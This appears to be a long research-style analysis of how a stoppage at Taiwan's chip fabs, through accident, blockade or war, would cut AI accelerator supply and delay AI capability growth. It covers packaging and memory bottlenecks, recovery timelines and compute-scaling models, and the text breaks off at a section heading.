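A fab that normally runs at 80% of capacity needs four weeks to make up for a one-week halt. At 95% it needs 19 weeks, and at 100% it can't catch up without new machines. Scrapped wafers and a slow restart would make the wait longer. TSMC could quickly replace the wafers it lost to bad photoresist in 2019 because demand was weak that year. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input was specialized and hard to replace.

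Stocks of finished chips could soften the effect of lost production, but TSMC tries to keep them from building up. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the racks, so that its chips won't sit in inventory.

TSMC could also give AI orders priority. Smartphone chips brought in 22% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 66% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators. If its fabs were damaged, TSMC could make fewer phone chips and use the freed capacity for AI accelerators made on the same process. This would help only if it had enough packaging capacity for the extra accelerators.

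### Wafers, packaging and memory at the end of 2026

At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how many machines it would need to buy to meet demand in 2026. A quarter later the estimate had risen to 1.5 times the original, and by July to 1.9 times, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電：AI產能追不上需求 20座晶圓廠同時蓋廠也不夠應付* (2026). TSMC was building or equipping about 20 plants at once, up from the usual four or five (SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*). One of its senior executives said even this was hardly enough.

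TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing plants by converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production and shifting work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. It would want to use the same measures after an accident, but using them now leaves less to gain from them later.

Packaging capacity is also short. Wei said in July that it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines had been full since 2024 and had orders into 2027, although the company planned to expand them by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. In October, Wei said that supply still fell short of demand, according to NOWnews.

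The memory shortage could last the longest. In October, SK Hynix warned that it might persist through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had already predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (Channel NewsAsia, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026).

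In March, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said the supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). Memory makers would have to raise output by at least a quarter to meet demand, and by more to have any spare capacity. He said adding wafers takes four to five years. Samsung's next large memory plant and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both due in 2028.

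SK Hynix has also committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to customers with long-term agreements. If an accident cut its output, customers without such contracts would probably lose their supply first.

These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers expect a shortage and order early. Investors are less certain. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If spending did slow, chipmakers would regain some spare capacity, and an accident would harm AI developers less.

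### TSMC's caution as a brake on AI

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson blames part of the shortage on TSMC's past decisions. He points out that the company's capital spending was roughly flat after 2021 and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while the big cloud companies began to spend far more on data centers after the release of ChatGPT. A fab takes two to three years to build, so the plants that TSMC didn't start then are missing now, a constraint Thompson calls the "TSMC brake."

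He considers TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are for plants and machines, which it must pay for even if orders don't arrive. If TSMC builds too much, it could face heavy losses and years of low prices. If it builds too little, cloud companies bear most of the cost because they lose sales for lack of chips. TSMC therefore has a reason to build less than its customers would like.

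Thompson argues that only competition will change this, and that cloud companies should help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative. Doing so might also reduce dependence on Taiwan. Companies are reluctant to pay for protection against a war that may never happen, but they might pay for a second supplier to get more chips.

In January, when TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, Wei said he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. In July he told analysts that he believed every customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." He probably meant that several customers were each counting on sales that only one of them could win. He also doubts that customers can switch chipmakers easily, because it takes about five years to learn a new process, test designs on it and reach high volume.

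TSMC has since decided to spend more. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and in October it left that range unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint is 51% more than the $41 billion it spent in 2025, whereas the January plan implied an increase of 32%. TSMC also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but gave no firm schedule. Goldman Sachs and UBS expect it to spend $85 billion to $90 billion worldwide in 2027.

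The brake is therefore looser than when Thompson wrote, but chip output will take time to rise. Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029.

More investment in 2023 would have made it easier for TSMC to recover from a virus or a bad batch of chemicals. It would have helped less against a disaster affecting all of Taiwan, since TSMC would probably have built much of the extra capacity there.

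### Do chips or electricity limit AI growth?

A loss of chips matters less if buyers already have more chips than they can power. If new accelerators sit in a warehouse for three months because data centers lack electricity, their owners could keep installing chips through a three-month halt in deliveries. If finished data centers have space and power for more chips, installations will slow as soon as deliveries fall.

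Wei says chips are the tighter limit. Cloud companies told him they had begun arranging power supplies five or six years earlier and that he should concentrate on making more chips. TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, cooling systems and server racks. By October, it had sent teams to the United States to look at data centers' construction and power supply, and Wei said their reports were positive.

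Others see a problem with the data centers. At TSMC's July call, a JPMorgan analyst asked about construction delays and the availability of power. Ganglani lists bottlenecks in data center construction among the reasons investors expected AI spending to slow. This concern is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build.

The cloud companies had a stake in their answers to Wei, because a buyer who wants more chips has little reason to admit that it might not be able to use them. But TSMC has a strong interest in finding out whether they can, since idle chips would lead to canceled orders later. For the largest cloud companies, chips seem to have been the main limit in 2026. Smaller companies may have more trouble getting power, and electricity could become the main limit for everyone once the new fabs open.

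### Plants that could run without Taiwan

Several companies make or plan to make leading-edge chips outside Taiwan. The table shows their progress at the end of 2026.

| Plant | Process | Volume production | Packaging for AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Already running | Mostly in Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | In Taiwan at first |
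| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm family | 2028 at the earliest | In Arizona if new plants open on time |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 | In Taiwan, or later Arizona |
| Samsung | 2 nm | Already running | Has its own |
| Intel | 2 nm class | Already running | Has its own |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | 2027 (target) | In development |
| Terafab, Texas | Not available | Second half of 2028 (target) | Not available |

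Companies seldom publish the monthly output of individual fabs. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. In 2022, it said that the first two fabs together would make more than 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month. TSMC's capacity target for the 3 nm process alone is 165,000 a month.

Arizona is the most useful of these sites for AI in the near term, because Nvidia already gets chips from the first fab. TSMC has finished building the second and is installing machines. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes it as a 2 nm fab, but in July Wei said TSMC was adding a 3 nm fab there. The third fab is due to receive its machines in September 2027 (Monica Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). 聯合新聞網 expects it to contribute from 2028 at the earliest.

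Much of Arizona's chip output still has to cross the Pacific for packaging, 정 noted in April in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*. TSMC has started work on a packaging plant in Arizona and aims to offer CoWoS there before 2029. The American packaging company Amkor plans to open its own Arizona plant sooner, in early 2028. In June, Amkor signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging in the state (Joseph Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

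Amkor's plant may not be enough to end Arizona's reliance on Taiwan for CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging, which has two stages. The first attaches the processor and memory to a silicon wafer with fine wiring, and the second mounts the result on a base that connects it to a circuit board. 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reports that Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL will build lines for the second stage. If they build only those lines, Arizona's accelerators will still need TSMC for the first stage.

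Samsung and Intel can make and package advanced chips without TSMC, but moving Nvidia's accelerators to their processes would take years. Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, could help sooner as an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. TSMC's Wei welcomed EMIB in July because customers who package chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. By October he was stressing that CoWoS remained customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網.

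Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, and Terafab, Elon Musk's project with Tesla and SpaceX, have never made chips in volume. Terafab aims to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production about a year later, a schedule that Musk admits is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC has discussed using part of the Terafab site but insists on running any fab it uses, while Musk wants Terafab to operate its own plants.

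### How much AI chip output would remain?

If every plant in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips would give a misleading idea of the loss. That share is between 60% and 80%, which suggests that 20% to 40% of production would continue. But an accelerator needs a processor, HBM and advanced packaging, so the scarcest of the three sets the limit:

remaining output = the smallest of (processors, HBM, packaging) still available, each as a share of the usual supply

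Packaging would be the scarcest input. TSMC does about 90% of CoWoS packaging, and its first plant for this work outside Taiwan hasn't opened. At most about 10% of the usual supply would therefore remain, no matter how many processors Arizona produced or how much HBM South Korea did.

The true figure is probably lower, because some of TSMC's packaging competitors, including SPIL and its parent company ASE, are also Taiwanese. If half of the other 10% is in Taiwan, then:

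100% − 90% − 5% = 5%

At the end of 2025, the world was buying about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a month. Of that, 5% to 10% is 65,000 to 130,000 a month.

This estimate is rough, and the assumption about the last 10% is a guess. The estimate covers only accelerators that use CoWoS or something close to it, so it leaves out those that Huawei and other Chinese companies make without TSMC. Intel and Samsung might also package some of the processors from Arizona, but only after engineers had redesigned and tested the packages. However, some of the surviving plants might run short of parts from Taiwan.

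### How fast other plants could fill the gap

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to add computing capacity at different scales, measured from the decision to invest until the new capacity is in use.

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab | About 2 years |
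| Build a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

An upgrade takes two years mainly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the fab must then install them and learn to make good chips with them. A new fab needs about three years of construction, plus time for planning and permits. TSMC's Arizona project fits the longer estimate, since TSMC announced it in 2020 and was still increasing the first fab's output in 2026. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026) reports that slow permits and a shortage of construction workers are delaying TSMC's American plans.

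If Taiwan's plants stopped at the end of 2026, Arizona's second fab would add processors from late 2027, but packaging would still limit the supply of accelerators. Amkor's packaging plant would open a few months later and TSMC's by the end of 2028, if both kept to schedule without help from Taiwan.

The past growth of CoWoS gives another way to estimate the recovery. Suppose that packaging companies elsewhere started with 10% of the old capacity and expanded it by 80% a year, as TSMC planned to do from 2022 to 2027:

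10% → 18% → 32% → 58% → 105%

Chip plants outside Taiwan would need about four years to replace what the world had lost, or about five if they started with 5%. Both figures are close to Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab.

In an emergency, companies might do better. Governments could speed up permits, and ASML could send machines meant for Taiwan to other countries. A packaging plant is also quicker to build than a fab. SK Hynix planned to finish its new HBM packaging and testing plant in South Korea about 20 months after starting construction. But TSMC achieved its growth with experienced engineers and nearby suppliers, and a new plant elsewhere might have neither. A substantial recovery seems likely to take at least two years, and a full one would probably take four or five.

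### The costs and hazards of new sites

TSMC's overseas fabs cost more to run than its fabs in Taiwan. 聯合新聞網 reports that they will reduce the company's gross margin by almost 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. TSMC expects sales to grow by 44% in 2026, to about $176 billion, so 2 points of margin would be about $3.5 billion. That is almost nine times what TSMC lost in the earthquakes of 2016, 2024 and 2025 combined.

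The overseas plants make more sense as protection against a much larger loss than earthquakes like those would cause, which would not justify the expense. TSMC also has other reasons to build them. Its American customers want chips made in the United States, and packaging the chips there would avoid a tariff of at least 15% on chips that come back from Taiwan.

Even so, Taiwan will remain the center of TSMC's production. The company plans to build 13 new fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan.

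Some of the other sites are also exposed to earthquakes, storms or power failures. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will be near the one that an earthquake stopped for a week in July 2026. Rapidus is building in Hokkaido, where an earthquake blacked out the whole island in 2018. TSMC is looking for another site in Texas, Terafab's home state, where a winter storm closed Samsung's plant in 2021. In Arizona, TSMC, Intel, Amkor and SPIL are creating a new cluster that a single power grid failure could disrupt.

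Spreading production over these places still reduces the risk of losing most of it at once, because an earthquake in Taiwan won't cut off the power in Texas. With more sites, chipmakers should expect more frequent local stoppages, but each would affect a smaller share of the world's supply.

Building fabs far apart offers less protection when they rely on the same suppliers. For example, many chipmaking machines contain rare-earth metals, whose export China restricts. In October, TSMC was in early talks with equipment makers about using less of these metals. TSMC's overseas fabs also depend on expertise from Taiwan, as the Kumamoto fab did after the earthquake.

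## How a loss of chips becomes a delay in AI capability

If every chip plant in Taiwan stopped, the rest of the world could at first make no more than about a tenth of the usual supply of AI accelerators. Chips already in data centers would keep working, but installed compute would fall behind its usual growth. The shortfall is simple to calculate, though researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on growth in compute.

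### How far installed compute falls behind

Suppose the world has 1 unit of installed compute and the total doubles every 12 months. Chipmakers normally add 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. If output stops for the whole first year, the world ends that year with 1 unit instead of 2, which puts it 12 months behind.

The delay after that depends on how much chipmakers can produce when they restart. If they produce as much as they would have without the halt, they add 2 units in the second year and the total reaches 3 instead of 4. The total would normally have passed 3 after 19 months, so at month 24 it is about 5 months behind. A year later the total is 7 instead of 8, which puts it a little over 2 months behind.

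If output resumes only where it left off, chipmakers add 1 unit in the second year and 2 in the third. Installed compute is then 2 units instead of 4 after the second year, and 4 instead of 8 after the third. It stays 12 months behind for as long as growth continues at the same rate.

For a return to the old path, the general formula is:

months behind = 12 × ln[g^(h+s) ÷ (g^(h+s) − g^h + 1)] ÷ ln g

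Here g is the factor by which compute grows each year, h is the length of the halt in years, and s is the number of years since output resumed.

Compute has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. It also sees weak signs of a further slowdown, though this may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. These figures describe chip output, but if output keeps growing at a steady rate, installed compute eventually grows at that rate too. The older figure of 3.3-fold a year for installed compute includes the surge of 2023.

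| Length of halt | Annual growth | Months behind when output resumes | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 12 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 2.5-fold | 12 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 2.5-fold | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Faster growth shortens the delay because it makes each later year's output larger relative to the lost production. If all production stopped for a week, installed compute would be less than three days behind a year later.

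Output can return to its old path only if companies keep building fabs and installing machines during the halt. The 2026 Kumamoto earthquake fits this case because it stopped TSMC's fab without delaying construction of the second one. A disaster that also kept builders, engineers and equipment makers from working would be closer to the case where the 12 months are never regained. Chipmakers could do better than either case if they had spare capacity to replace the lost chips, but they had very little in late 2026.

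### What developers can do with the chips they have

A loss of chips might delay a leading AI developer less than the world as a whole, because the developer could rent chips from other owners, who hold most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI was already raising its share. A developer growing fourfold a year could stay on course through a six-month halt by doubling its share of the world's compute. But its rivals would be bidding for the same chips, and they couldn't all succeed.

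A developer could also serve fewer customers and use the freed chips for research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a scenario in which an AI company uses 50% of its compute for research on more capable systems, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Cutting the customers' share to 20% would let it raise capability research to 75%. That 1.5-fold increase equals about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. But the company would lose revenue that it needs to pay for chips, and it could make this change only once.

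Developers use most of their R&D compute, which covers research and training, for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. In a shortage, a developer could therefore protect its next big training run by canceling experiments. The next system might arrive on time, but later ones would be delayed because the company would have found fewer improvements to its methods.

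Total compute may understate what developers would lose. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total compute had grown 2.6-fold. New chips seem to be especially good at running agents, so a year without them would hold back automated researchers more than you would expect from the loss of compute alone.

### Time horizon and the growth of compute

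*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

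Their model makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train an equally capable system. Developers raise A by running experiments, which use compute E:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^b

The constant k sets the scale, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed this kind of equation for research in general.

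When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at a constant level. For that to happen, E^λ and A^b must grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ b) × growth rate of E

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

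growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ b) × growth rate of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates, which implies that γ was constant too. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

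Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ b, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89. When compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles every seven months, in line with METR's trend. If compute grew only twofold a year, the horizon would take almost 14 months to double.

The result assumes that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. Adding researchers, whether human or AI, makes no difference in the basic model, so the model rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% in the basic model.

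To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, which varies about 10,000-fold across the two families. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. They also measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

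If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for systems trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute.

This test supports only half of the model because it holds algorithms fixed. It shows the effect of compute under a given training method, but not whether better methods depend on compute, which matters more for a chip shortage.

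The researchers applied their formula to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which implied that its compute would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. On that path, AI systems would not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are even longer, and the one for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

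Such a slowdown could happen without a disaster. Epoch AI expects investors to fund larger computing projects in steps, checking the returns after each one, and expects the steps to take longer to build. A supply shock would add to this slowdown, and recovery would take longer because slower growth makes a lost year of output harder to make up.

### Faster progress since the forecast

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the forecast assumed. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered its figures for recent systems by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% reliability.

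Compute growth did not speed up to match. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. With a multiplier of 0.89, that would require compute to grow more than tenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold. So either the multiplier increased or something besides compute sped up progress.

These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about a chip shortage. A shortage would set developers back more than before if new training methods have made each addition of compute more valuable, but less if AI systems have started to speed up research without needing many more chips. The time horizons can't show which explanation is right, because compute was growing the whole time.

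At least the forecast's dates look too late. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 doublings longer. AI systems would reach that horizon in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. They would therefore reach month-long tasks before or just as OpenAI's projected slowdown began, and the long delays would affect harder milestones instead.

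### A tenfold cut in R&D compute

Unlike a halt at the fabs, an attack on data centers could take away chips that developers already have. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of AI progress called the AI Futures Model. Simulations with a modified version suggest that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would slow progress by a factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The comparison assumes that neither developer's compute is growing. Both have to progress between the same two milestones, but one has only a tenth as much compute as the other. The slowdown would be greater compared with a developer that kept adding chips at the normal rate.

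The modified model treats training as a flow because better algorithms don't improve training that has already happened. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute to train its best system and then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient. The existing system stays the same, so the company has to use more compute with the new algorithm to benefit from the discovery.

Many other models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency. This works fairly well while compute grows smoothly, but poorly after a sudden cut. If compute fell tenfold, dividing the total by ten would exaggerate the delay, because the company would still have the system it trained before the cut. Leaving the total unchanged would understate the delay, because the formula would apply each new algorithm's efficiency gains to years of past training, even though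 that training used older algorithms.

In the flow version, capability depends on effective training compute X, which builds up as the company trains. If T is the training compute used per year, then:

growth rate of X = T × A ÷ X

A tenfold cut in T at first makes progress ten times slower. But algorithms keep improving while X grows slowly, so the growth rate of X recovers until it equals that of A.

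The lasting slowdown, N, follows from comparing the two developers at the same level of capability. The one with less compute takes longer to get there and has better algorithms when it arrives. Call its advantage in algorithmic efficiency q. Since it has a tenth of the training compute but uses it q times as efficiently, its progress is slower by:

N = 10 ÷ q

Its algorithms also improve more slowly. Its research effort is r times smaller, and its ideas are harder to find by a factor of q^b because it has already made more of the easy discoveries. At the steady state, capability and algorithms grow at the same rate, so this gives the same slowdown:

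N = r × q^b

Replacing q with 10 ÷ N and solving for N gives:

N = 10^(b/(1+b)) × r^(1/(1+b))

If b = 1 and r = 3.16, N is the square root of 10 × 3.16, or about 5.6. Setting r to 3.16, the square root of 10, assumes that a hundredfold increase in experiments raises research effort tenfold. Interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggested that the effect is weaker, and that ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. With r = 2.5, N is 5.

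The result is more sensitive to b. With r at 3.16, N rises from about 4 when b is 0.25 to about 7.5 when b is 3. If ideas barely get harder to find, only the loss of research effort matters and N approaches r. If they get harder very quickly, better algorithms can't make up for the missing compute and N approaches 10. Much of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. Faster improvement from the same growth in effort would imply a lower b, and so a smaller slowdown.

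The model probably understates the slowdown somewhat, because it treats all AI development as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start a new system from scratch, for example to change the basic design. That would take much longer with a tenth of the compute.

### Would AI keep improving without new chips?

If compute stops growing, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues predicts that the time horizon stops growing too. But in the AI Futures Model, developers continue to find better algorithms with the chips they have, and more capable AI helps them do it.

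The zero exaggerates the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply. Their formula describes steady growth after algorithms have adjusted to it, and algorithms adjust slowly to a complete freeze. In their equation for A, a constant amount of experimentation still produces improvements every year, but at a falling rate.

The help that researchers get from better AI could keep that rate from falling so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this feedback by multiplying three quantities:

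- The return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve compared with the growth in research effort. Their estimate is about 1.
- The increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Their rough estimate is 9%, or 0.09.
- The response of that score to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The product is about 0.6. If compute and human staff stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down with a product below 1 and speed up with a product above 1.

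The 9% is the weakest of these numbers. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when the company's best systems scored about 16 points higher than in early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since the 16th root of 4 is 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but they expect the feedback to get stronger as AI improves.

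These numbers allow a rough estimate of the delay from a freeze. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, compute grows 2.5-fold, and b is 1. If compute stops growing for t years and the feedback has strength G, algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of:

[1 + (1 − G) × ln 3 × t]^(1/(1−G))

When G = 1, this becomes 3^t, the usual rate. The table shows the result as the number of months capability would be behind its usual path when the freeze ends.

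| What happens to algorithms | 1-year freeze | 2-year freeze | 4-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop improving | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| They improve without help from better AI (G = 0) | 8 months | 17 months | 38 months |
| They improve with some help (G = 0.6) | 7 months | 15 months | 33 months |
| They improve at the usual rate (G = 1) | 5 months | 11 months | 22 months |

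For a one-year halt, the strength of the feedback makes a difference of only about three months, as long as algorithms keep improving at all. The dispute matters much more if the halt lasts several years.

In two other models, AI also keeps improving during a freeze. In the AI Futures Model, with one forecaster's settings, a system that can automate coding arrives in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the delay is only about a year, because developers will have installed more chips by then and have less progress left to make.

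Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute and increases tenfold as AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In his scenario, that transition takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. His equations give about 32 months if compute stays at its starting level, and about 100 months if it stays at a tenth of that level. Progress still accelerates in both cases, because his model does not make new ideas harder to find over time. Gan chose the model's values to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

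### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Every row of the table except the top one assumes that new algorithms work equally well with any amount of compute. Whether they do is, according to Epoch AI, a central question in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. If the most important advances are useful only in very large training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually be unable to use those advances.

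There is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who estimated that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a simple formula, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 30 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. If T also rises to 30, capability jumps to 900. In such a world, a long chip shortage would first slow AI progress and then stop it. But developers would have a stock of unused ideas when supplies returned, so capability could then catch up faster than usual.

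Gundlach's finding may partly reflect what developers chose to look for. They expected to have far more compute each year, so they had reason to seek methods that work best in very large systems. If chips stopped arriving, they would probably look harder for methods that suit the compute they already had. Past data can't show how many such methods exist.

Experiments could also be a bottleneck, because even a large number of excellent AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments may limit progress in this way. In its model, however, better technology also gets more AI research out of each unit of compute, so the research workforce could grow without new chips.

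Forethought, a research organization, argues that software progress could accelerate by itself after AI takes over AI research, if the returns to that research are high enough. Returns fall as ideas get harder to find and when many researchers duplicate work on the same problems. Progress would also slow as algorithms approached their maximum efficiency. If returns were high enough and experiments didn't become a bottleneck, a chip shortage late in AI development might cause only a short delay.

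For now, the evidence favors slower progress over a stop or an acceleration. Developers find improvements with a fixed amount of compute, but the rough estimate of 0.6 is well below the level at which progress would sustain itself. That estimate could soon be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

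AI companies have most of the evidence that outsiders would need. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how fast each is growing. The companies could also report the training compute of their recent systems, which would make estimates of algorithmic progress more reliable. Current estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for small systems to 10-fold a year, and some cover only the main stage of training.

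Testing new algorithms in training runs of several sizes would show whether the best ones need large runs. If an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large systems, developers could keep benefiting from such discoveries during a chip shortage. If the savings appear only in the largest systems, developers would soon need more chips.

The most direct test would be to give research teams different amounts of compute and labor at random and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Companies could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labor instead of hiring people, or they could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. An earlier attempt using historical data on wages and compute prices was inconclusive.

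## A blockade or war over Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy, but China claims it as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Earthquakes and computer viruses have stopped some of Taiwan's fabs for days or weeks. A war could stop all of them for years, and a blockade could keep chips from leaving the island even if the fabs kept running.

Four events would affect chip supply in different ways:

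- In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop ships bound for Taiwan, inspect them and turn some of them back.
- In a full blockade, the Chinese navy and air force would try to close every sea and air route.
- In the third case, China would invade and capture the fabs intact.
- In the fourth, the invasion would end with the fabs in ruins.

Continuum Economics, a consultancy, describes a quarantine as aggressive but short of a formal blockade, and possibly only temporary and partial. China has practiced for both. Its recent exercises have focused increasingly on controlling the air and sea routes to Taiwan, according to a 2026 report by Taiwan's defense ministry that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP covered in *Taiwan diz que China está a intensificar preparativos para eventual bloqueio* (2026).

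The table gives a rough judgment of each event's effects.

| | Quarantine | Full blockade | Invasion, fabs intact | Invasion, fabs destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Late or reduced | Stocks only | Depends on damage to the grid | No longer the limit |
| Chemicals and spare parts | Delayed, some sent by air | Stocks only | Foreign suppliers probably stop deliveries | Needed only for rebuilding |
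| Staff | At work | Foreign engineers may leave | Some flee or refuse to work | Survivors may work abroad |
| Chip exports | Continue by air | Almost none | Whatever China allows | None |
| How long production could last | Months or longer | Weeks to a few months | Days, with a doubtful restart | Ends at once |

### How many days of gas Taiwan has

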